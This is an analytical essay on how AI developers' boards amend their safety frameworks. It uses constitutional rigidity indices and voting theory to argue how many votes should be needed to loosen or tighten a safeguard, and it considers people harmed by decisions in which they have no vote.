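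The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework. The grade is a poor measure of rigidity because it covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and a company can describe all of that thoroughly in a document it is free to rewrite.

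Stelling and colleagues also ranked Anthropic first, but the two results are not independent. They work at SaferAI, a research organisation whose indicators and evidence the Future of Life Institute used for this part of its index. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, however, and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to be cautious about the letter grades, but less so about the weakened pledges, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

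Some of the findings would be useful in an index of rigidity, especially those about who can stop a deployment. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without its executives' agreement, and they recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Stelling and colleagues found that a developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk.

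### Scoring a framework by hand

An index of rigidity should score each commitment separately, because a developer can protect some parts of a framework better than others. It would need to record whose consent a change requires, whether those people can realistically refuse, how long the change takes and what the developer must publish about it. It would also need to cover the other ways out of a commitment, which are loose wording, escape clauses and open breach, and to score loosening separately from tightening. The overall score should be the difficulty of the easiest way out, because a developer needs only one. When a constitution offers several amendment procedures, Tsebelis instead scores the one listed first and subtracts 0.01, although he acknowledges that politicians will pick the easiest.

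Anthropic's amendment procedure shows how much a rigidity score depends on judgment. The board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and this requirement scores 0.50 if the board decides by simple majority. The board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but this adds only 0.01 because the Trust cannot block changes. The total is 0.51, near the bottom of Tsebelis's range of 0.50 to 1.51 for democracies.

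But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also have to propose the change. Tsebelis counts an elected president as a separate obstacle if the president's approval is necessary. Treating Anthropic's chief executive the same way would add 0.50, for a total of 1.01, and the policy would then seem harder to amend than the German constitution.

The lower score makes more sense because the purpose is to find out what could stop a company's leaders from loosening a commitment, and the chief executive is one of those leaders. Even 0.51 may be too high if the directors usually defer to management, just as a second legislative chamber adds little constraint when it resembles the first. The Trust's power to elect some of the directors adds some constraint, but how much depends on how those directors vote when they disagree with the chief executive, which outsiders rarely learn.

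OpenAI's Preparedness Framework scores 0.02 if the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the board's power to reverse a change each count as a minor rule. The gap between that and Anthropic's 0.51 exaggerates the practical difference if Anthropic's board seldom refuses a change, but it does reflect that Anthropic needs its board's approval in advance and OpenAI does not.

All of Anthropic's promises also get the same amendment score, although they do not bind equally. The company would need the board's approval to drop its regular risk reports, but it can miss a goal on its safety roadmap without amending anything. A complete score for the roadmap goals would therefore be much lower than 0.51.

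The number of times a commitment is revised is a poor measure of its rigidity, because it depends on how many changes people want as well as on how hard each one is to make. Anthropic's four amendments between April and July 2026 therefore don't by themselves show that its commitments are flexible. Suppose staff at one company propose ten changes a year and the board rejects six, while staff at another propose one and the board accepts it. The first company amends its framework four times as often, even though its procedure is stricter.

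Developers have many reasons to revise their frameworks while models and evidence are changing quickly. Their frameworks are also long and detailed, and Tsebelis found in earlier work that countries revise long constitutions more often than their amendment rules would suggest. Some revisions, such as Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, mostly tighten a framework or add to it, so they reveal little about how hard it would be to loosen. A framework may also stay unchanged without being rigid, because its wording is vague or because no model has yet made it hard to follow.

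Better evidence would come from failed attempts to loosen a commitment, or from attempts that staff abandoned because they expected a refusal. Companies seldom publish either, though disclosing how many amendments their boards had rejected would reveal nothing about their models.

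## How many people should have to agree before a safety rule is loosened?

A board that needs seven votes out of nine to change its safety framework will reject some changes that a simple majority would pass. An index would score the stricter board as more rigid, but the score would not show whether the company had chosen a good rule. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock choose the voting rule that places the least burden on the people who live under it.

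### The two costs of a voting rule

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the book's sixth chapter, describes a person who must pick a rule for a long series of group decisions and cannot predict which of them will go their way. For each possible rule, the person adds up two costs. The external cost is the loss they expect from decisions the group makes against their interest. The decision cost is the time, bargaining and delay it takes to get enough people to agree. The best rule has the lowest total.

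External cost is highest when any one member can act for the whole group. The chapter describes a town that pays for its roads with a property tax and repairs a street whenever a resident asks. The resident gets most of the benefit and pays a tiny share of the bill, so the town repairs far too many streets. If two residents have to agree, fewer repairs will go against a given taxpayer's interest, and the expected loss keeps falling as the required number rises. It reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody willingly consents to a decision that leaves them worse off.

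Reaching a decision gets harder as the rule requires more votes, and the difficulty rises fastest near unanimity. On a board that needs five votes out of nine, directors can ignore a colleague who demands too much and seek another director's vote instead. If the board needs all nine votes, any director can block the decision and hold out for most of the gain.

*The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, illustrates the difference with zoning. In some towns, a fifth of the neighbouring property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. A stubborn neighbour will probably accept a reasonable payment from a builder, since too few others may join a protest. If the builder needed everyone's consent, the same neighbour could demand the project's whole profit.

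### Why unanimity is the benchmark

If bargaining took no time or effort, the person choosing the rule would always choose unanimity. *The Rule of Unanimity* explains why with the example of a factory whose smoke dirties nearby houses. If the smoke does more damage than it would cost to stop, the homeowners can pay for cleaner equipment and still be better off, so everyone would vote for some version of that deal. If no payment could win everyone over, the damage was smaller than the cost of ending it. Unanimous consent therefore shows that a change makes nobody worse off, which no smaller majority can guarantee.

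But bargaining takes time and effort, which for many decisions outweigh the harm it would prevent. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect people to agree in advance, perhaps unanimously, to let smaller majorities decide many things. They describe majority rule as one of many "practical expedients" and see no general reason to prefer 51% to 49%. They also expect people to want different rules for different decisions, with something close to unanimity where the group could take away a person's property. By the same reasoning, a developer might let a simple majority of directors change the format of its risk reports but require more votes to raise a capability threshold.

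The argument fits a company's board only in part. A director who opposes loosening a safeguard is usually not defending their own property, and paying them to change their vote would be bribery. The legitimate way to win them over is to improve the proposal, for example by adding monitoring or releasing the model to fewer customers at first. A high threshold may therefore do more good on a board than the argument about hold-outs suggests, because winning the last vote can require a better safeguard. Nine directors can also usually reach agreement more easily than a legislature can. However, directors may disagree about facts as well as interests, and the calculus leaves out how voting can pool what each of them knows.

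### A board of nine

Suppose a nine-member board must approve any loosening of its company's safety framework, and let x be the share of votes required. Let the external cost be 100(1 − x)² and the decision cost 40x². These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured either cost for a safety framework. The curves have roughly the shapes that Buchanan and Tullock describe, with the external cost falling from 100 to zero and the decision cost rising from zero to 40 as x rises from 0 to 1.

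The total is lowest where a slightly stricter rule would reduce the external cost by exactly as much as it would raise the decision cost. This happens when 200(1 − x) = 80x, so x = 100/140, or about 0.71. That is 6.4 votes out of nine, so the board has to compare the totals for six and seven. Delay does more harm when the evidence changes every month, so the last column of the table shows the total with a higher decision cost of 100x².

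| Votes needed | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if delay is dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.9 | 7.9 | 38.8 | 50.6 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 12.3 | 32.1 | 50.6 |
| 6 | 11.1 | 17.8 | 28.9 | 55.6 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 24.2 | 29.1 | 65.4 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 31.6 | 32.8 | 80.2 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 |

Six votes is the best rule by a small margin. If the decision cost were 35x², seven would be better. A board that used this method could probably rule out a simple majority and unanimity, but it would need implausibly precise estimates of its costs to choose between six and seven. The smooth formula also leaves out the jump in bargaining costs that Buchanan and Tullock expect at the ninth vote. Adding it would make unanimity look worse, but six would still be the best choice.

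When delay is more harmful, the minimum falls to x = 100/200, or one half. Four and five votes then have the same total cost, but under a four-vote rule two groups of directors could pass opposite amendments on the same day, so the board should choose five. The board is still worse off than before, because moving from six votes to five raises the external cost from 11.1 to 19.8. It accepts nearly 80% more expected harm from bad decisions to save time.

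Jehiel and Compte, in *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, find a similar trade-off with a different model, in which a large committee considers random proposals until enough members accept one. The committee waits too long if it requires unanimity and accepts poor proposals if it requires only a weak majority. The best threshold equals the probability that a given member gains more from a proposal than the average member does. Suppose a typical proposal gives eight people a gain of 2 each and the ninth a loss of 7. The average gain is 1, and eight of the nine gain more than that, so the best threshold is eight-ninths. Loosening a safeguard may often follow this pattern, with modest gains for most people and a severe loss for a few. That would favour a high threshold, though the result is only a rough guide for a board as small as nine.

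### When the curves bend the other way

In the nine-member example, the best rule is somewhere in the middle because both cost curves are convex (they bend upwards). The first few additional votes remove a lot of external cost, and the last few add a lot of decision cost. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, points out that the curves need not have these shapes. If both are concave (they bend downwards), their sum is also concave and has its lowest point at one end. The best rule is then either unanimity or no collective vote at all.

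Buchanan and Tullock drew an external-cost curve that stays high until the voting rule requires nearly everyone to agree. They used it for decisions that could confiscate a person's property.

On a company's board, raising the number of votes needed to loosen a safety rule could easily add little protection at first. Suppose that seven of the nine directors nearly always vote with the chief executive and the other two are independent. Requiring five, six or seven votes would then stop almost nothing the chief executive wants. Requiring eight would offer some protection, because at least one independent director would have to agree.

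As a rough illustration, if the external cost is instead 100(1 − x²), which falls slowly at first and fastest at the end, and the decision cost stays at 40x², the total is 100 − 60x². That is 73.3 for six votes, 52.6 for eight and 40 for nine, so unanimity is best. If the decision cost rises to 100x², the total is 100 at every threshold, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one. The same rise from 40 to 100 moved the first board's best threshold by only one vote. At 120x², the total is lowest when no vote is held.

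Nguyen equates "no vote" with leaving people to act privately, which in a company would presumably mean letting management decide. OpenAI's process for amending its Preparedness Framework already comes close to this. But Buchanan and Tullock also describe a person who would rather the group did not act at all than act without near-unanimous consent. If the action is loosening a safeguard, "no vote" for this person would mean keeping the safeguard as it is. The cost curves alone do not show which of the two a developer should choose, because that depends on whether management or the existing rule is the greater danger.

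The board with seven loyal directors also breaks one of the method's assumptions. Buchanan and Tullock warn that their analysis has little relevance where people can foresee permanent coalitions, because those who expect to win every vote have no reason to choose a rule that protects the losers. The remedy is to change who votes. Under a six-vote rule, seven loyal directors can loosen a safety rule without anyone else's support. If the company replaced two of them with independent directors, the same six-vote rule would require at least one independent vote.

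### A strict rule also protects bad rules

Unanimity protects people against harmful changes, but not against harm that the existing rule already causes. Rae (1975) raises this objection in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, arguing that inaction is also a policy choice and that under unanimity one person can impose it on everyone else. In Rae's example, the owner of a twenty-seventh fur coat can withhold consent and keep the coat rather than help feed someone else's sick child.

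Anthropic's old three-month testing interval, which led to rushed evaluations, is a milder case. If lengthening it had required a unanimous board vote, one director who assumed that more frequent testing was safer could have blocked the change and kept the evaluations rushed.

Cebula and Kafoglis (1982), in *In Search of Optimum "Relative Unanimity"*, try to settle the dispute by including the value lost when decisions are blocked. They start from a simple majority and ask what the group gains and loses as the rule becomes stricter. If each step towards unanimity blocks more value than it protects, a simple majority is best and Rae is right; if the reverse is true, unanimity is best. They think the best rule is most likely somewhere in between, because each member's power to block grows as the threshold rises and decisions become rarer at an increasing rate. For a safety framework, then,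 the best threshold depends on how often the company's existing rules are harmful, which the published record doesn't show.

Munger and Vanberg (2021) give a more philosophical defence of strict rules in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*. They divide the objection into two complaints, that strict rules favour the existing arrangement over its alternatives and that they favour the people who like it over the people who don't. Both are true of any supermajority rule. If three voters out of five want a change and the rule requires two-thirds, the two who oppose it win. Munger and Vanberg reply that anyone who wants to override those two needs a standard other than agreement for judging which arrangement is legitimate, and they doubt that critics can supply one.

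This reply is weaker for safety rules than for constitutions. It assumes that everyone affected is a party to the agreement, but most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no vote on the developer's board. Directors can also judge a rule partly by whether it makes severe harm less likely, which does not depend on agreement. The evidence is often ambiguous, but they can at least argue about it without first deciding whose consent counts.

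A developer could partly answer Rae's objection by requiring many votes to loosen a safeguard and few to tighten it. If both took the same large majority, a mistaken loosening would be hard to reverse. For example, if a board drops outside testing by six votes to three and needs six votes to restore it, four directors can keep it from being restored. Requiring fewer votes to tighten would not have helped with Anthropic's testing interval, though, because a longer interval looks like a loosening even when it leads to better tests.

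### Who pays for delay

In the nine-member example, urgency lowered the best threshold only because it made delay more harmful without making bad decisions more harmful. If the external cost is a(1 − x)² and the decision cost is bx², the best share is a/(a + b), which depends only on the ratio of a to b. Suppose evidence arrives faster and the board has to vote twice as often. It will spend twice as much time deciding and have twice as many chances to make a harmful decision, so both costs double and the best share stays at 0.71. The share also stays at 0.71 if delay becomes two and a half times as harmful and more capable models make each mistake two and a half times as harmful. Fast-moving evidence alone therefore doesn't justify a lower threshold.

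The losses from delay also depend on what the board is voting on. A safeguard stays in force while directors debate loosening it. The company loses sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor, and customers wait. Some outsiders may lose more, such as security teams that could have used the model to find flaws before attackers did. The people the safeguard protects usually lose nothing from this delay, but they do lose when the board is slow to tighten a rule. In Buchanan and Tullock's method, one person bears both the losses from delay and the harm from a bad decision, and so can weigh one against the other. A company that sets its own threshold bears most of the losses from delay but only part of the harm.

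For tightening, the relative sizes of the two costs might plausibly be reversed, since a needless precaution costs the company some revenue, while a late one could be disastrous. With an external cost of 40(1 − x)² and a decision cost of 100x², the best share is 40/140, or about 0.29, and the best whole number is three votes out of nine. If loosening takes six votes, however, the three directors who voted against loosening a safeguard could immediately restore it. Four votes is the lowest threshold that prevents this, because at most three directors can have opposed a loosening that passed.

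Directors should also be wary of claims that a loosening is urgent, because the managers who propose it are usually the ones who estimate the harm from waiting. Caution matters most when the board could not reverse its decision, as when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and others copy them. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner, 2012) models voters who can approve an irreversible project now or wait until they know more about whether they want it, and finds that the best rule in this model is a supermajority. A company that gives a few customers access through its own servers can withdraw it the next day, so its board could reasonably require fewer votes.

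## When does a supermajority decide better than a simple majority?

The threshold in the cost-curve model depends on its curves, which nobody has measured. Other results in voting theory start from assumptions about the voters, and the best threshold depends on whether a vote expresses what a person wants, as in most elections, or what a person believes to be true, as on a jury. Directors' votes on a safeguard express some of each.

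### When votes express interests

In 1969 Douglas Rae asked which voting rule a person should choose to be on the losing side as rarely as possible. He assumed that everyone is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, and that people vote independently. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority is the single best rule under these assumptions. On a board of nine, a given director would lose 36% of the time if proposals needed five votes, 45% if they needed seven, and almost 50% if they needed all nine. A director loses less than half the time only because their vote is sometimes decisive, which happens most often when proposals need five votes.

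The result treats being outvoted and being blocked as equally bad. Suppose instead that each opponent of a change would lose R times as much as each supporter would gain. The group then benefits overall only if the share in favour exceeds R/(1 + R). If R is 3, the share must exceed three-quarters, so a group of nine needs seven votes. If R is 10, it needs all nine.

Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, find that a simple majority is often best even when people are unsure how strongly they will feel, as long as the two options start on an equal footing. It can fail when people's preferences are correlated. In a safety framework, the options may not start on an equal footing, because a bad loosening can do far more harm than a needless safeguard. Directors appointed by the same people may well have correlated preferences too.

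*Incomplete Social Contracts* (Aghion and Bolton, 2003) gives a different argument for a supermajority. As in Buchanan and Tullock's analysis, people choose a rule before they know how later decisions will affect them, and unanimity would do no harm if winners could compensate losers at no extra cost. But suppose a change would give eight people a gain of 1 each and a ninth person a loss of 4, and each unit of compensation costs the eight 2.5 to deliver. Compensating the ninth would cost them 10, more than the 8 they gain, so unanimity would block a change that leaves the group better off by 4. The best threshold therefore balances protection for minorities against the group's ability to adapt.

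The model applies fairly well to a board if compensation means improving the proposal. A high threshold then blocks little when the improvement is easy to make, but much more when the only remedy is to abandon the release. However, the model assumes that the voters are the people who gain and lose, and most directors are not.

### Going round in circles

A supermajority requirement can also stop a board from reversing itself endlessly. Suppose nine directors must choose between 30 days of outside testing before a release, 10 days, and none. Three rank the options in that order. Three prefer 10 days, then none, then 30. The last three prefer none, then 30 days, then 10, because they think a short test would delay the release and still reveal too little. Six directors would then vote to replace 10 days with 30, six to replace 30 with none, and six to replace none with 10. Whoever controls the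 agenda can get any of the three outcomes by choosing when to stop the voting.

Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. A seven-vote rule prevents this one, but MacIver (2017) points out in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that no fixed share short of unanimity prevents cycles for every number of options. With N options, cycles can occur at majorities of up to 1 − 1/N. On a board of nine, requiring seven votes rules out cycles among up to four options, and requiring eight rules them out among up to eight.

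*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) shows that a much lower threshold is enough if voters prefer policies closer to their ideal and those ideals spread smoothly around a centre, without separate camps. Under a 64% rule, a proposal at the average ideal then never loses to a rival, however many dimensions the policy has. The threshold needed is one half with one dimension, such as the length of testing, and 5/9 with two. It rises towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, as more dimensions are added.

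This result doesn't carry over to a small board, because nine people cannot form a smooth distribution. The directors in the testing example are in three camps, and rounding 64% up to six votes out of nine would leave their cycle intact. *The probability of condorcet cycles and super majority rules* (Balasko and Cres, 1997) finds that cycles become rare across all possible distributions of preferences as the required majority rises. This is somewhat reassuring, but a board's preferences are not a random draw from those distributions.

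The voting rule itself may also be unstable. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), call a rule self-stable if no alternative could defeat it in a vote held under that rule. If a board decides by five votes and six directors would prefer a seven-vote rule, the five-vote rule is not self-stable, since those six can replace it. Barberà and Jackson also consider constitutions with one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing the thresholds.

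The number of votes needed to change the voting rule matters a great deal in a company. Suppose loosening a safeguard takes seven votes but changing the voting rule takes five. Five directors who want to loosen the safeguard can first lower the requirement to five and then pass the change. The seven-vote rule would protect the safeguard only if changing the rule also took seven votes.

### Votes as evidence

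Many disputes about a safeguard are about facts, such as whether a model can really do what a test suggests. Suppose each director judges correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and that before the vote a proposal to loosen the safeguard is as likely to be right as wrong. Each vote in favour multiplies the odds that the proposal is right by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same factor. If p = 0.7, the factor is 7/3, so a six-to-three vote in favour, with a margin of three votes, gives odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, that the proposal is right.

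If a wrong loosening costs R times as much as a wrong refusal, the board should loosen only when the odds reach R to 1. The margin must therefore be at least

ln R / ln(p/(1 − p)).

This is a special case of a theorem in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984). The theorem also covers uneven starting odds and voters of unequal skill. The table shows the odds that loosening a commitment is right, given each possible vote count that approves it.

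| Vote for and against | Directors 60% accurate | 70% accurate | 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 6–3 | 3.4 to 1 | 12.7 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 7–2 | 7.6 to 1 | 69 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 8–1 | 17 to 1 | 377 to 1 | 16,384 to 1 |
| 9–0 | 38 to 1 | 2,050 to 1 | 262,144 to 1 |

With 70% accuracy, R = 10 requires a margin of 2.7, which takes six votes, and R = 100 requires a margin of 5.4, which takes eight. Seven votes are not enough at R = 100 because they give odds of only 69 to 1.

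When directors are less accurate, more of them need to agree. At 60% accuracy, R = 10 requires eight votes, and at R = 100 the board should keep the safeguard even if the directors vote unanimously against it. Strong evidence for a proposal before the vote reduces the number of votes needed. If 70%-accurate directors start out believing that a proposal has an 80% chance of being right, R = 100 requires seven votes instead of eight.

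The formula requires the same margin of votes whatever the size of the group, so it favours supermajorities mainly in small groups. In an assembly of 101 equally accurate members, a vote of 54 to 47 would be enough at R = 100. In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) make the same point about small assemblies and cite evidence that smaller American state legislatures are more likely to require special majorities. The formula therefore supports a supermajority rule more strongly for a corporate board than for a parliament.

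Absences matter for the same reason. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) distinguishes rules that count all members from rules that count only those voting. If six of the nine directors attend, a rule of two-thirds of those present lets four loosen a safeguard over two objections. If each director is right 70% of the time, that margin of two gives odds of only 5.4 to 1 that the four are right. A rule requiring six votes regardless of attendance would need all six to agree.

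### Why loosening and tightening need different thresholds

Directors must decide whether the company needs a safeguard both when they vote to remove it and when they vote to restore it. The consequences of a mistake are the same however the motion is worded. So if R is 10 and removing the safeguard should take at least six votes, restoring it should take only four. If R is 100, removal should take eight votes and restoration two.

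On a board of nine, the two thresholds add up to ten. When R = 10, they are six votes to loosen and four to tighten, the same thresholds a board needs to be able to reverse a mistaken loosening.

The board has to know which majority a decision requires before it votes. Aidt and Giovannoni study constitutions with separate majority rules for high-cost and low-cost decisions, and find that such a system works only if someone can verify the cost beforehand. A company's managers could describe a loosening as a clarification. Google DeepMind, for example, said it had "sharpened" its thresholds when it removed a number from one of them. A cautious default would be to require the larger majority for any amendment that permits something the old text prohibited. This rule would also cover some improvements, such as Anthropic's longer testing interval, but it would be hard to evade.

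### Nine directors reading one evaluation

The odds in the table assume that each director brings separate evidence, but on most boards the directors read the same evaluation, written by the same staff. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence is common in courts and expert panels. Adding voters then helps the group work out what the evidence suggests, but it cannot correct misleading evidence.

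Suppose an evaluation is right 80% of the time, and nine directors each interpret it correctly 70% of the time. If all nine vote to loosen, they have almost certainly understood the evaluation, but it still has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The odds that loosening is right therefore can't exceed 4 to 1, so no vote of any size can justify it at R = 10.

If a second evaluation with the same accuracy and independent errors agreed with the first, the odds would rise to 16 to 1. At R = 100, the board would need four such evaluations in agreement. A company with one source of evidence therefore gains more from commissioning a second than from raising its threshold from six votes to eight. The second source must also be free to disagree. Irregular's results on Astra, for example, partly disagreed with the findings of OpenAI's own experts.

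Directors may also follow one another. Grofman and colleagues consider voters who sometimes copy an opinion leader. Suppose the chief executive judges with 70% accuracy, and the other eight directors copy the chief executive half the time and otherwise judge independently with the same accuracy. A unanimous vote then gives odds of about 20 to 1, compared with 2,050 to 1 if all nine judge independently. If one director dissents, the odds fall to 6.5 to 1, so a company with R = 10 should not loosen on that vote. Secret ballots, or written opinions submitted before the chief executive speaks, could make the same nine votes much more informative.

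### When unanimity changes how people vote

A strict rule can also give honest directors a reason to vote against their own judgment, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed for juries in 1998. Suppose loosening a commitment requires all nine votes, and one director thinks it is dangerous. That director's vote changes the outcome only if the other eight have voted in favour. If the eight voted honestly, the odds are still 377 to 1 that the change is safe, even after counting the ninth director's doubt, so the doubter should vote with them. But every doubtful director can reason this way, and a unanimous vote is then much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

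The damage unanimity does depends on R, how many times worse it is to pass a harmful loosening than to block a sound one. If each of nine directors judges correctly 70% of the time and R = 3, doubtful directors under unanimity vote to loosen slightly more than half the time in equilibrium (where nobody gains by voting differently). Unanimity then lets through 2.9% of harmful loosenings and blocks 74% of sound ones. A six-vote rule, under which directors do best by voting honestly, is better on both counts, letting through 2.5% and blocking 27%. At R = 10, unanimity lets through only 0.4% of harmful loosenings but blocks 86% of sound ones. The six-vote rule's rates stay the same, and it still does less harm overall.

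Directors usually talk before they vote, which jurors in this model cannot do. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2014) shows that jurors may vote honestly again, and unanimity can even perform best, if they communicate or if a hung jury leads to a new trial. A board can discuss a proposal and also bring it back next month. The warning about strategic voting therefore applies only weakly to directors who share a goal and speak freely, but more strongly if directors hide their doubts from the chief executive.

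### Voting while evidence is still arriving

So far the board has voted once, on fixed evidence. But often it can learn whether loosening a commitment was wise only by trying it, for example by releasing a model to a few customers. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009) models a group that repeatedly chooses between a safe policy with a known payoff and a risky one that turns out well for some members and badly for others.

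A group that decides by simple majority can refuse to try a risky policy even when its members would lose nothing from the trial itself. Suppose the safe policy gives each of nine people a payoff of 1, while the risky one gives winners 1.5 and losers nothing. One trial would immediately reveal who wins, and five winners could then impose the risky policy on everyone else. If winning is rare, a winning majority will usually be no larger than five, so a person's expected payoff when one forms is about 5/9 of 1.5, or 0.83. That is worse than the safe policy, so everyone votes against the trial. Strulovici calls the risk of being outvoted by the winners the loser trap. If continuing the risky policy took seven votes, the expected payoff would be at least 7/9 of 1.5, or about 1.17, and everyone would agree to try it.

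A high threshold may also end a policy that is good for the group, because too few members vote to continue it. Strulovici shows that no fixed threshold is best in all circumstances. When good results arrive as separate events, so that a period without them is a bad sign, the group does best with a threshold that rises on a schedule set at the start. As time passes, more members should have learned that they benefit from the policy, so the group can reasonably require more votes to continue it.

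The theoretical advantage may not hold for real voters. In *Collective experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020) tested a simple version of the theory in the laboratory. Groups using simple majority did better than groups using the theoretically optimal rule, which prevented participants from voting at intermediate stages. Vetoes look less promising even in theory. In *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules*, Bowen and Anesi find that a committee without veto players can experiment optimally if it can redistribute even small amounts between members, but one with veto players needs to redistribute much more.

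Requiring more votes as time passes also doesn't fit most safety decisions, where the informative events are accidents. If a limited release goes three months without one, the case for continuing is somewhat stronger, and the passage of time alone is no reason to require more votes. In the bad-news version of Strulovici's model, a group may be too reluctant to start and then too slow to stop, because members who have not yet been hurt can outvote those who have.

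A board could reduce the risk of stopping a release too late by having its approval lapse after a serious incident. Continuing would then require six new votes in favor, so four directors could end the release. Without that provision, directors who wanted to stop would need to assemble a majority while the release was still running.

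## What changes when the harm falls on people who have no vote?

A voting rule protects the people who vote. Buchanan and Tullock's case for unanimity depends on this, because a group that needs everyone's consent cannot harm its members against their will. *The Rule of Unanimity* gives the example of owners who drill into the same oil pool. If they must all agree on drilling quotas, each can refuse one that would hurt them. But if the drilling also polluted a nearby town's water, the owners could unanimously agree to continue, because the townspeople have no vote.

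A company's board is in much the same position. If it loosens a safeguard against cyberattacks, the company earns the extra revenue, while hospitals, banks and their customers suffer most of the damage when attackers misuse the model. The directors bear some of the harm through lawsuits and lost trust. If they bear a tenth of it, the cost curves that made six votes out of nine the best rule would make two votes the best rule for the directors.

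Brennan (2012), in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent*, points out that ordinary markets can also harm people who have no say, because a sale needs the consent of only two parties but can impose losses on many others. Brennan suggests that losses people never agreed to may deserve more weight than the time voters voluntarily spend bargaining. That would favour a higher voting threshold, but outsiders would benefit only if some voters care about their losses.

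### How far a higher threshold protects outsiders

Suppose a nine-member board considers a proposal to loosen a safety commitment in a way that would harm the public, and each director independently objects with probability 0.2. If the proposal needs six votes to pass, four objections block it, which happens about 9% of the time. If it needs eight votes, two objections are enough, and the board blocks it 56% of the time. If the vote must be unanimous, one objection is enough, and the board blocks it 87% of the time (1 − 0.8⁹). The table shows how often the board blocks a proposal if directors are more or less likely to object.

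| Chance that each director objects | Six votes needed | Seven | Eight | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 26% | 56% | 87% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 77% | 93% | 99% |

No voting threshold protects outsiders if no director would object. Under a six-vote rule, increasing each director's chance of objecting from 0.2 to 0.4 protects outsiders almost as well as raising the threshold to eight votes.

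The figures overstate the benefit of strict rules if directors think alike. Suppose each director still objects to 20% of harmful loosenings, but all nine object to the same ones. Every threshold then blocks 20% of harmful loosenings, and unanimity is no better than a simple majority.

Strict rules also block harmless loosenings. If each director mistakenly objects to 5% of them, a unanimity rule blocks 37%. Changing who sits on the board can stop harmful loosenings while blocking fewer harmless ones. If the company gives two of the nine seats to people who always object to a harmful loosening, the six-vote rule blocks 42% of harmful loosenings instead of 9%. Even if those two directors opposed every loosening, the board would block only about 4% of the harmless ones.

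### Voice and veto

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. It proposes that each company name the people who can stop a system, publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and provide proof that somebody has used or tested the power to stop. An advantage of this proposal is that a company could publish all this without waiting for its rivals. But publication alone gives no outsider the power to refuse, which the paper leaves to later contracts and laws.

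Companies can also consult the public. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) accepts that Anthropic showed this is technically feasible when it used public input to write principles for a model. But the company kept the authority to adopt those principles. Consulting the public before a vote on a safeguard would protect outsiders only by making directors more likely to object. As the table shows, that could still help outsiders a lot if directors would otherwise hear only from the managers who want the change.

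A veto is stronger, but the company cannot give one to everybody. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes how hold-outs can stop a town from buying 1,000 owners' land for a park, even when a sale could benefit everyone. An AI developer that needed the consent of everyone its model might harm would face the same problem with billions of people. A workable veto therefore has to belong to a representative, such as a public official or an independent body, and somebody must decide whom that representative serves.

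### Who counts as affected?

In political theory, the all-affected principle is the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it back to Roman law. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its best-known modern form. His version applied only to governments, but many later writers extend it to companies. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, and he also saw how far it could reach. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

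The principle is hard to apply even to one decision. If only the people a decision actually harms may vote on it, nobody can list the voters beforehand, because who is harmed depends partly on what is decided. A hospital might be attacked only if the board loosens the safeguard. The philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone a decision might possibly affect. For a model that could attack computers anywhere, that means nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it can no longer serve the principle's purpose of limiting who may vote.

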